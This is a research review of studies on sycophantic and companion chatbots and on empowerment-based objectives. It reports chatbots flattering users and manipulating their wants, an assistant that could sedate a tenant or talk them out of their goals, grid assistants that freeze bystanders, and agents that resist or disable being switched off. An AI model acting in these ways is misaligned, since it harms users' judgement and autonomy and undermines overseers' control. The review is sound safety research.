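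Wang and colleagues consider the shift towards empathy a success, with some justification. People in trouble often want someone to listen before they want advice, and a judge model rated the trained chatbots higher at both empathy and crafting solutions. The chatbots' advice was also more welcome when they gave it. But the result depended on the simulated user. When the researchers made the users more reserved and demanding, the version that reasoned before replying got worse at suggesting solutions, probably because most conversations never reached the point where a suggestion was appropriate.

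Of the policies in the boiler example, the experiment most resembles SOOTHE, but it does not demonstrate altered reports, lowered wants or lost ability. The model could only talk, so it could not choose between contacting a landlord and neglecting to. Its instructions also told it to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The experiment does show that a developer can quite easily train a chatbot on an emotion score, and that the score need not measure whether anything in the user's life has improved. Earlier tests found that the score correlates well with a standard questionnaire about relationships, but that correlation might not hold once a model is trained to maximise the score.

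### Flattery and people's judgement

Simulated users can't show whether flattery changes real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

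They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments that used imaginary disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

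People nevertheless preferred the flattery. In the live conversations, they rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to come back. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

This is the clearest evidence of altered reports in people, since users rated the chatbot more highly even though it made them worse judges of their own conduct. It comes close to user wireheading, although nobody was training these chatbots on the participants' ratings. The chatbots may also have lowered some users' wants, because people who think they did nothing wrong see little to put right. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to a stated intention to return, which is much weaker than being unable to cope without a chatbot.

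The comparison may also overstate the effect of flattery. The other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, and part of the difference could come from that criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They measured people's views right after a single conversation, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

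### Comfort now and wellbeing later

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed both problems by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

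The flattering chatbot made people feel better after each conversation and more understood, but it had no detectable advantage over the other chatbots in emotional wellbeing. People who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, so the researchers think they had come to see those people differently. Users of the neutral chatbot felt distinctly better understood by other people than by the AI, but this gap nearly disappeared among users of the flattering one.

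These effects are small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which flattery would matter most. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirming. The trial offers some evidence of altered reports, because people credited the flattering chatbot with helping although the researchers found no lasting benefit. There is a hint of lowered wants in a separate experiment with 592 people, in which people felt less need to discuss the problem with a friend or relative after one flattering conversation. That might be a loss if the friend would have disagreed with them, but they might also just have finished thinking about the problem.

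Chatbots can attract people without agreeing with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted one language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by controlled amounts. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

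In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, and those who had used a warm version were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate falls to 11 people.

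This is a mild version of what Berridge and Kringelbach suspect happened to B-19, who kept pressing his button without seeming to enjoy it much. Developers often collect ratings from single conversations, and so measure a warm chatbot when it is most appealing. The most extreme version put people off, and a moderately warm one produced the most attachment. Models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level on the researchers' scale.

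The effect on wellbeing was close to zero. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over time. After a month, emotional health was the same in the warm and cold groups, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Any important average effect, good or bad, would probably have shown up. People who discussed personal problems finished the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that political talk helped a little and personal talk had no effect, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

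Kirk and colleagues' results don't show lowered wants or lost ability. If anything, the warm chatbots gave people a new desire for more of the chatbot, which is a different problem from MAKE CONTENT. The results also don't show much pacification, since nobody's distress stayed lower for long.

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the title of the experiment's report, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. But *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Neither finding shows any of the three routes, but the first matters for all of them, because an assistant can only talk someone out of wanting a warm flat if people act on what it tells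 them.

### Companions, and life without a chatbot

Some studies of companion chatbots have found benefits or no effect. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises evidence that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment by giving people someone to talk to who makes them feel heard. It also cites evidence that heavy, emotionally dependent use can crowd out human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for people who already have little support. These findings are compatible, since a chatbot that relieves loneliness in the moment may still do harm when used heavily.

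*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of this size could miss small effects, but its results are a reason not to treat every enjoyable habit as an addiction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) concludes that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. That association is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people whose friendships are already fading may be more likely to keep using a companion.

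Researchers can also study how chatbots affect users by having people stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half to do so for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

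The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. If so, an assistant may isolate people slightly just by being a convenient place to ask questions, even if it doesn't flatter them or try to befriend them.

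Mood did not change, so an assistant that measured only how its users felt from day to day would have missed the effect on loneliness. There is no sign that the chatbots were keeping distress down, so this isn't pacification. The participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just given up AI may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

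Trials use volunteers and fixed schedules, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

The researchers define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. They could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for "reality distortion" if the chatbot confirms a delusion, and severe potential for "action distortion" if the user hands it many personal decisions.

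Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

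These are probably underestimates, since few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. On the other hand, "potential" covers many conversations that did no harm. Even a rate of one in 1,300 would amount to about 76,000 conversations a day for a service that handled 100 million. Ratings from late 2024 to late 2025 suggest that the problem became more common, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

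The most important result for a developer is that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and so supplies the reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. These findings support the worry about altered reports with evidence from real use. They cannot prove that disempowerment caused the good ratings, and some people may simply want to defer to someone else.

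Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment limits what their study can show about lost ability. They deliberately leave out the loss of skills that people don't need in order to see clearly and act on their values, as when someone with satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars. They also leave out bad circumstances. A tenant who sees clearly that the flat is freezing, and does what they can about it, counts as empowered even if the boiler is never fixed. MAKE CONTENT would count as disempowering because it replaces the tenant's values, but a measure like this one would not by itself give an assistant a reason to repair anything.

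### How far this is from sedation

None of these studies found that a chatbot had sedated anyone, and the effects they did find fall far short of sedation. In the trials, people who used chatbots carried on with their daily lives. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in working hours between people who had given up AI and people who had not. Someone who has been flattered too much may be wrong about a quarrel, but they can still think about it, and a blunt friend might change their mind the next day.

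Dependence is a more plausible route to lost ability, since people tend to get worse at things they no longer do for themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to write at every step of a romance and sent its messages almost unchanged, without learning to manage on their own, but nobody tested what those users could do without it. Zhao and colleagues had people abstain from chatbots, and two weeks after the trial ended, those who had abstained for longer felt more competent and more autonomous, by about 0.18 standard deviations each. These were self-reports rather than test results, and the groups had not differed on them at the end of the abstinence period. About 76% of the long-abstinence group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the other group, so the difference may partly reflect who replied.

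Small average effects are also compatible with severe harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young chatbot users, but their trial could not have reproduced such cases because it used short sessions and constant monitoring. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for groups who were especially susceptible to flattery and found none, even among people with weak social ties, which is somewhat reassuring. But Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave good advice to all but 2% of its simulated users, and a developer who looked only at the average would have thought it was safe.

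## Terms that preserve the user's control over events

A developer who cannot rely on what users report could add a separate term to the assistant's objective that rewards it for leaving users able to act. The best-known candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens later, and calculating it requires no information about how the person feels.

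### Control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of communication. An engineer judges a telephone line by how much the signal at one end determines the signal that arrives at the other. For empowerment, the person's action *A* goes in at one end and a later state of the world *S*′ comes out at the other. The mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′|*A*)

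Here *H*(*S*′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and *H*(*S*′|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the action. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing among the available actions could produce:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), over all action distributions *p*(*a*)

Suppose the cold tenant has an electric heater with settings for off, low and high, but the low setting is broken and gives no heat. The tenant has three actions but only two possible outcomes, a cold room or a warm one. Picking settings evenly at random would leave the room cold two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information between setting and outcome would be 0.92 bits. Choosing high half the time would raise this to 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow, so the tenant's empowerment is 1 bit. Fixing the low setting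 would add a third outcome and raise empowerment to log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that perfect control over *N* distinguishable states gives log₂*N* bits.

Unreliable equipment reduces empowerment. If the heater had only on and off settings, and did the opposite of what the tenant chose 10% of the time, the tenant would have 0.53 bits of empowerment. If it came on at random whatever the tenant did, knowing the setting would not help predict the room's state, so *H*(*S*′|*A*) would equal *H*(*S*′) and empowerment would be zero. Empowerment would also be zero if the heater were dead, because the room would always be cold, leaving no uncertainty for the tenant's choice to remove.

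The formula takes a maximum because empowerment concerns what a person could do. A tenant who always leaves the heater on could still turn it off, but the mutual information calculated from their actual behaviour is zero because that behaviour never varies. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, stress that the distribution over actions that achieves the maximum differs from the one that governs how an agent acts. For longer plans, the input is a sequence of actions. A person with *k* actions at each of *n* steps has at most *n* log₂*k* bits of empowerment.

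In many versions, the output of the channel is what the person later perceives, so influence counts only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. Heavy sedation would lower this kind of empowerment because a drugged tenant both does less and notices less. Some evidence also suggests that people dislike having little control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects the measure with learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea that people can suffer when their actions seem to have random effects or none. It also cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration.

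### Empowering someone else

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power for itself, so the developer of an assistant has it maximise the user's empowerment instead. The assistant's behaviour then becomes part of the channel from the user's actions to their results. If the assistant keeps a door shut, for example, walking forward has the same result as standing still, whereas opening the door lets the user reach somewhere new. The assistant can therefore give the user more control without knowing where the user wants to go.

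In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) suggested empowerment as a substitute for Asimov's laws. Their robot tries to keep its own empowerment high, which gives it a reason to preserve itself. It does the same for the human's empowerment, which gives it a reason to protect the human, since an injured person can do less. It also tries to keep the human's influence over it high, which gives it a reason to respond to what people do. The robot doesn't need to understand a word like "harm", but Salge and Polani demonstrated the approach only in simple proof-of-principle scenarios. The writer Jacob Cannell later argued that human empowerment could serve as an AI's whole objective.

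In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added the human's empowerment to the assistant's existing reward as a regulariser. In their first test, a simulated person stood on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but had no access to the person's goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

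| Assistant, with the person starting at the centre | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was longer or left out the right goal, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto that goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither made any more progress. The empowering assistant was slower but did not need a list.

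Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as unsuitable for robots that must act in real time. So for a test with real people, Du and colleagues used a rough proxy instead. From each state, their program simulated ten random action sequences and measured the variance of the final states.

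The test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, which could override their commands but were not given the flags' location. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the variance term and 17% when it did not. They also said the copilot with the variance term made parts of the game easier. They rated their control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

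Du and colleagues set the weight at only 0.001. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air can still go to many places, whereas one on the ground cannot, even if it has landed where the player wanted.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes three measures of the choice open to another agent, the leader. The measures are meant for a helper that learns by watching, without a simulator. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within *n* steps. Entropic choice is the uncertainty about where the leader will be after *n* steps, given its usual behaviour. Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

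In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded one helper only for the leader's immediate choice, and it did about as well as a helper that shared the leader's reward. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a useless one. The measure suits this game because a leader with a good partner can go for any of several apples. In ordinary life it would often mislead, because a tenant who knows exactly what to do next would score zero, as if they had no choice.

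### Estimates learned from behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for larger environments. It drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment and uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between people's actual actions and what happens afterwards, summed over time with less weight on later steps. An assistant can estimate this from observed behaviour, without searching through everything a person might have done.

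The method trains two neural networks to recognise which future states followed from a situation and which came from somewhere else. Only one network receives the human's action as input. If that network is much better at picking out the real future, the action must have affected what happened. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two networks' scores, which estimates the mutual information.

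Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, using a program that imitated human players as the partner instead of a real person. In the most cramped of three kitchens, their assistant and its partner scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. Its lead over random movement was smaller in the other two kitchens (72 against 59, and 8.4 against 6.0).

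They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a certain average reward, which measures how far they get what they want. The proof assumes that the human can eventually reach any state, that they usually pick good actions, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. The last assumption is very strong, since people care a great deal about whether the boiler works and hardly at all about where each speck of dust lies.

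A year later the same group applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), training assistants that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. Such assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block, finds that it relies on a wrong guess, and has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

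The algorithm takes a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each remaining token (a word or part of a word). The algorithm finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to produce only that. If the next 12 tokens are almost certain and the 13th could be many things, the assistant learns to suggest only the first 12.

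The effective empowerment of writing a token cannot exceed the uncertainty about which token the person will write. Predictable text must therefore have low empowerment, and the assistant can take it over. But some unpredictable text also has low empowerment. For example, a programmer could name a variable in a hundred ways without affecting what the program does, and the assistant would still stop there because it couldn't predict the name.

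In simulations on 554 programming problems, a language model playing the programmer solved more than twice as many problems with a small assistant trained this way as with the best alternative method. Ellis and colleagues then compared the assistant with an untrained one in a study of 18 people, and 78% said they preferred the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208 against 333), but people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they accepted.

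The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the untrained assistant's, so people may have preferred them only because they were shorter. The study did not test whether participants kept more of their skill or control, and every task was a competition-style puzzle. Still, it shows that a developer can train a language model to leave decisions to its user without asking anyone for ratings, which removes one incentive for the model to flatter.

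### How much weight the boiler assistant needs

The boiler example needs only a simple version of the term. Let *G* be the number of goals within the tenant's reach. If each goal is a distinct outcome that the tenant can reliably bring about, and the tenant controls nothing else, then their empowerment is log₂*G*. With *D* for total distress, the assistant maximises

−*D* + λ log₂*G*

Eight reachable goals are worth 3 bits, four are worth 2 and one is worth nothing.

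| Policy | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | −25 + 3λ | −25 | −22 | 5 |
| SOOTHE | −40 + 2λ | −40 | −38 | −20 |
| SEDATE | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| MAKE CONTENT | −3 + 3λ | −3 | 0 | 27 |

HELP causes 23 more points of distress than SEDATE and preserves 3 more bits, so it outscores SEDATE only if λ is above 23/3, or about 7.7. MAKE CONTENT also preserves 3 more bits but causes only one more point of distress, so it outscores SEDATE once λ exceeds 1/3. A fairly small weight therefore stops the assistant from sedating the tenant, but the assistant then talks them out of their wishes instead of repairing the boiler. Raising the weight further does not change this, because HELP and MAKE CONTENT both earn 3λ and MAKE CONTENT stays 22 points ahead.

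Empowerment depends only on which actions a person has and what would follow from each, not on what the person wants. If a tenant no longer cares about having friends to dinner but could still invite them, the measure counts that possibility at full value.

Effective empowerment may not avoid this problem, even though it depends on what people actually do. A tenant who wants nothing may spend every day in the same way, which would lower their score, but a tenant who rings the landlord at nine every morning is just as predictable. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to act in a fixed way, whereas maximising this kind of information requires some randomness. A contented tenant who acts aimlessly could therefore score higher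 than a determined one.

If the developer had another way to rule out MAKE CONTENT, a weight of 8 would make the assistant choose HELP. But the same weight would apply to everything else the assistant did. Suppose the tenant wanted to accept a demanding job that would put four of their eight goals out of reach. They would lose 1 bit, or 8 points, so the assistant would have a reason to talk them out of it unless the job spared them more than 8 points of distress. Myers and colleagues give a similar example. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

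Sedation also lowers empowerment less reliably than the table suggests. The maximum in the formula covers every way a person could act, including ways they would never think of. If the developer defines the tenant's actions as the movements their body can make, a tenant on a mild sedative can still perform almost all of them and loses little empowerment, even if they no longer have the will to pick up the phone. To measure the loss, the developer would need a model of what a drugged person can plan and carry out.

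### Control over things nobody cares about

The worked example counts only goals the tenant once had, but empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that counting every outcome can lead an assistant to make seriously bad choices.

In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant chooses between two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that do not affect any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in all. The second interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switchboard, even though it leaves every goal unattainable. The difference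 in empowerment between the two interfaces grows without limit as the designer adds switches.

An assistant in the cold flat could do something similar with smart light bulbs. A tenant who could switch each of 20 bulbs separately would control 20 bits of their surroundings, compared with 3 bits for their eight goals. At a weight of 8 points per bit, the bulbs would be worth 160 points. Installing them would do no harm, but an assistant with the time or money for only one project would buy the bulbs and leave the boiler broken.

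Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to make the measure fail, so they also simulated 1,000 random environments without useless options. In each one, they ranked 50 states by empowerment and by how well a rational person could attain their goals. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement averaged 0.58. Empowerment is a fair guide to people's ability to get what they want when everything they can affect matters to them, but it becomes a worse guide as useless options are added.

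One remedy is to specify in advance which parts of the future state count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts that an agent seeks to control, and the calculation ignores the rest. A developer could include heating, health and friends and leave out the light bulbs. But any such list will be incomplete, which brings back the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces channel capacity with a measure of how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals.

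Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people know what their actions do. Suppose an electrician rewired a flat overnight so that the light switch rang the doorbell and the thermostat turned on the oven. Each control would still have a distinct effect, so the tenant's empowerment would be the same as before, but they would no longer know which control did what. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same weakness in a related measure, which does not change when a program randomly reassigns the keys on a user's keyboard.

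### Looking ahead, and estimating badly

An assistant has to choose a time horizon over which to measure the user's control. Franzmeyer and colleagues placed the target of the leader, the agent being helped, at the end of a dead-end corridor, where there are few places to go. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, which kept the leader in the open where it had more choice. With a longer horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper left the entrance clear.

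Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on the same test and on another in which the helper had to open a door. The helper opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead and left the corridor clear only when it looked one step ahead, so no horizon they tried worked in both tests. They suspect that the method's proxy was partly measuring the helper's own options.

In the boiler example, if the assistant adds the empowerment term only once, at the end of the plan, the weight it needs grows with the plan's length, because the gap in distress between HELP and SEDATE keeps widening. Over 100 days, HELP would total 115 points of distress and SEDATE 20, so the weight would have to exceed about 32. If the assistant adds the term every day instead, a weight just under 1 is enough for either ten or 100 days. Adding the term daily therefore works better against sedation, though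 it does nothing about MAKE CONTENT.

Estimation errors matter because an assistant will seek out any situation that its estimate overrates. For example, if the heating in a flat comes on and goes off at random, the temperature varies a lot but the tenant controls none of it. True empowerment is zero, but an assistant that measured variance could prefer this flat to one with a working thermostat. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise everywhere. Their method scored 5 in the cramped kitchen, far below random movement, which shows how harmful a poor estimate can be.

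### People the assistant does not work for

If the landlord employs one engineer for the whole building, an assistant that gets its own tenant to the front of the queue leaves a neighbour cold for longer. A term that covers only the tenant's empowerment does not penalise the assistant for this.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of harm in simulations. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals while an assistant tries to help the user. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

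They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Bystanders disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystanders disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

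The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and waited inside it. When the bystander began in a corner behind a box, the assistant left them there, because freeing them would not have benefited the user. Assistants that could freeze people did so when the bystander came near the user. These harms occurred because the objective left out the bystander's empowerment, not because the assistants had any motive to harm the bystander.

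The rate in the last row is probably very high because an assistant that follows the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant calculates the user's options assuming that the bystander will move at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that it therefore already allows for those movements and gains less by stopping them. The assistant used for comparison presumably also froze the bystander at random, which may make the trained one look better than it is.

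The middling rates are harder to interpret because the paper counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could produce a rate near 50% by chance. The measure is also narrow. The program varies only the bystander's first move, then has everyone move at random, and looks just three steps ahead, so it can detect a box in the way but not the loss of a long-term opportunity. The figures are good evidence that helping one person can easily take control away from another, and that the assistant's objective affects how often this happens. They don't show how often it would happen outside a grid of 25 squares.

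Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts where people also had to fetch a key. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users reached their goals significantly less often.

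The researchers chose equal weights for simplicity, and they say there is no correct answer about whose control should come first. A developer would have to decide how much weight to give a neighbour's options relative to a tenant's distress. The assistant would also need to know what every affected person can do, which may be feasible for one bystander on a grid but is much harder for a building full of neighbours it has never met.

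## Counting the goals a user could still reach

Empowerment counts every outcome a tenant can control, even the pattern of 20 light bulbs. A developer could instead list things people might want and measure how many of them the tenant could still get. The idea comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent causes while doing its job. A robot that crosses a room by the shortest route may break a vase if its reward doesn't take vases into account.

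### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it puts parts of the world out of reach. If an agent doing its best would need *N* steps to get from state *x* to state *y*, the reachability of *y* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the expected value of γ^*N*

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, falls as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if there is no way to get there. Relative reachability compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, which is how the world might otherwise have been:

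*d* = the average, over all states *y*, of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β*d*, where the designer chooses the weight β. Because the average covers every state, the penalty grows with the damage. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it was no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

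The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. The baseline can also be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a test with that baseline, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it was smashed, then put the vase back to be smashed.

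Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one moment. They call this the stepwise inaction baseline. Their penalty, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|, over all auxiliary goals *i*

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

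*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues usually gave their agent 30 sets of random rewards for different states, and in one test five were enough. Most goals become harder to reach if the agent wedges a crate in a corner or gets stuck, so protecting random goals tends to protect the ones people care about. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its world passed all five of their tests, which covered irreversible damage, injury to a person and resistance to being switched off. A version that learned without such a model failed the test for resistance to being switched off.

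This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that has been switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes. A working boiler makes more things possible than a broken one, so repairing it could be penalised.

The designer must also choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the system runs. Its statistical techniques guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

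Both penalties have a more basic defect as ways to protect a user, because they measure what the agent could still do. Suppose an assistant that already manages the tenant's bank account changes the password and keeps it. The assistant can still make every payment it could make before, so neither penalty has to rise, although the tenant can no longer pay for anything. Sedation may also add little to either penalty, because if the assistant can stop the drug whenever it likes, the tenant could be alert again within a few hours. Permanent harm would raise the penalties, since if the tenant died, for example, the assistant could no longer reach a state in which the tenant hosts a dinner. Neither penalty gives the assistant a reason to repair the boiler, because both compare acting with doing nothing.

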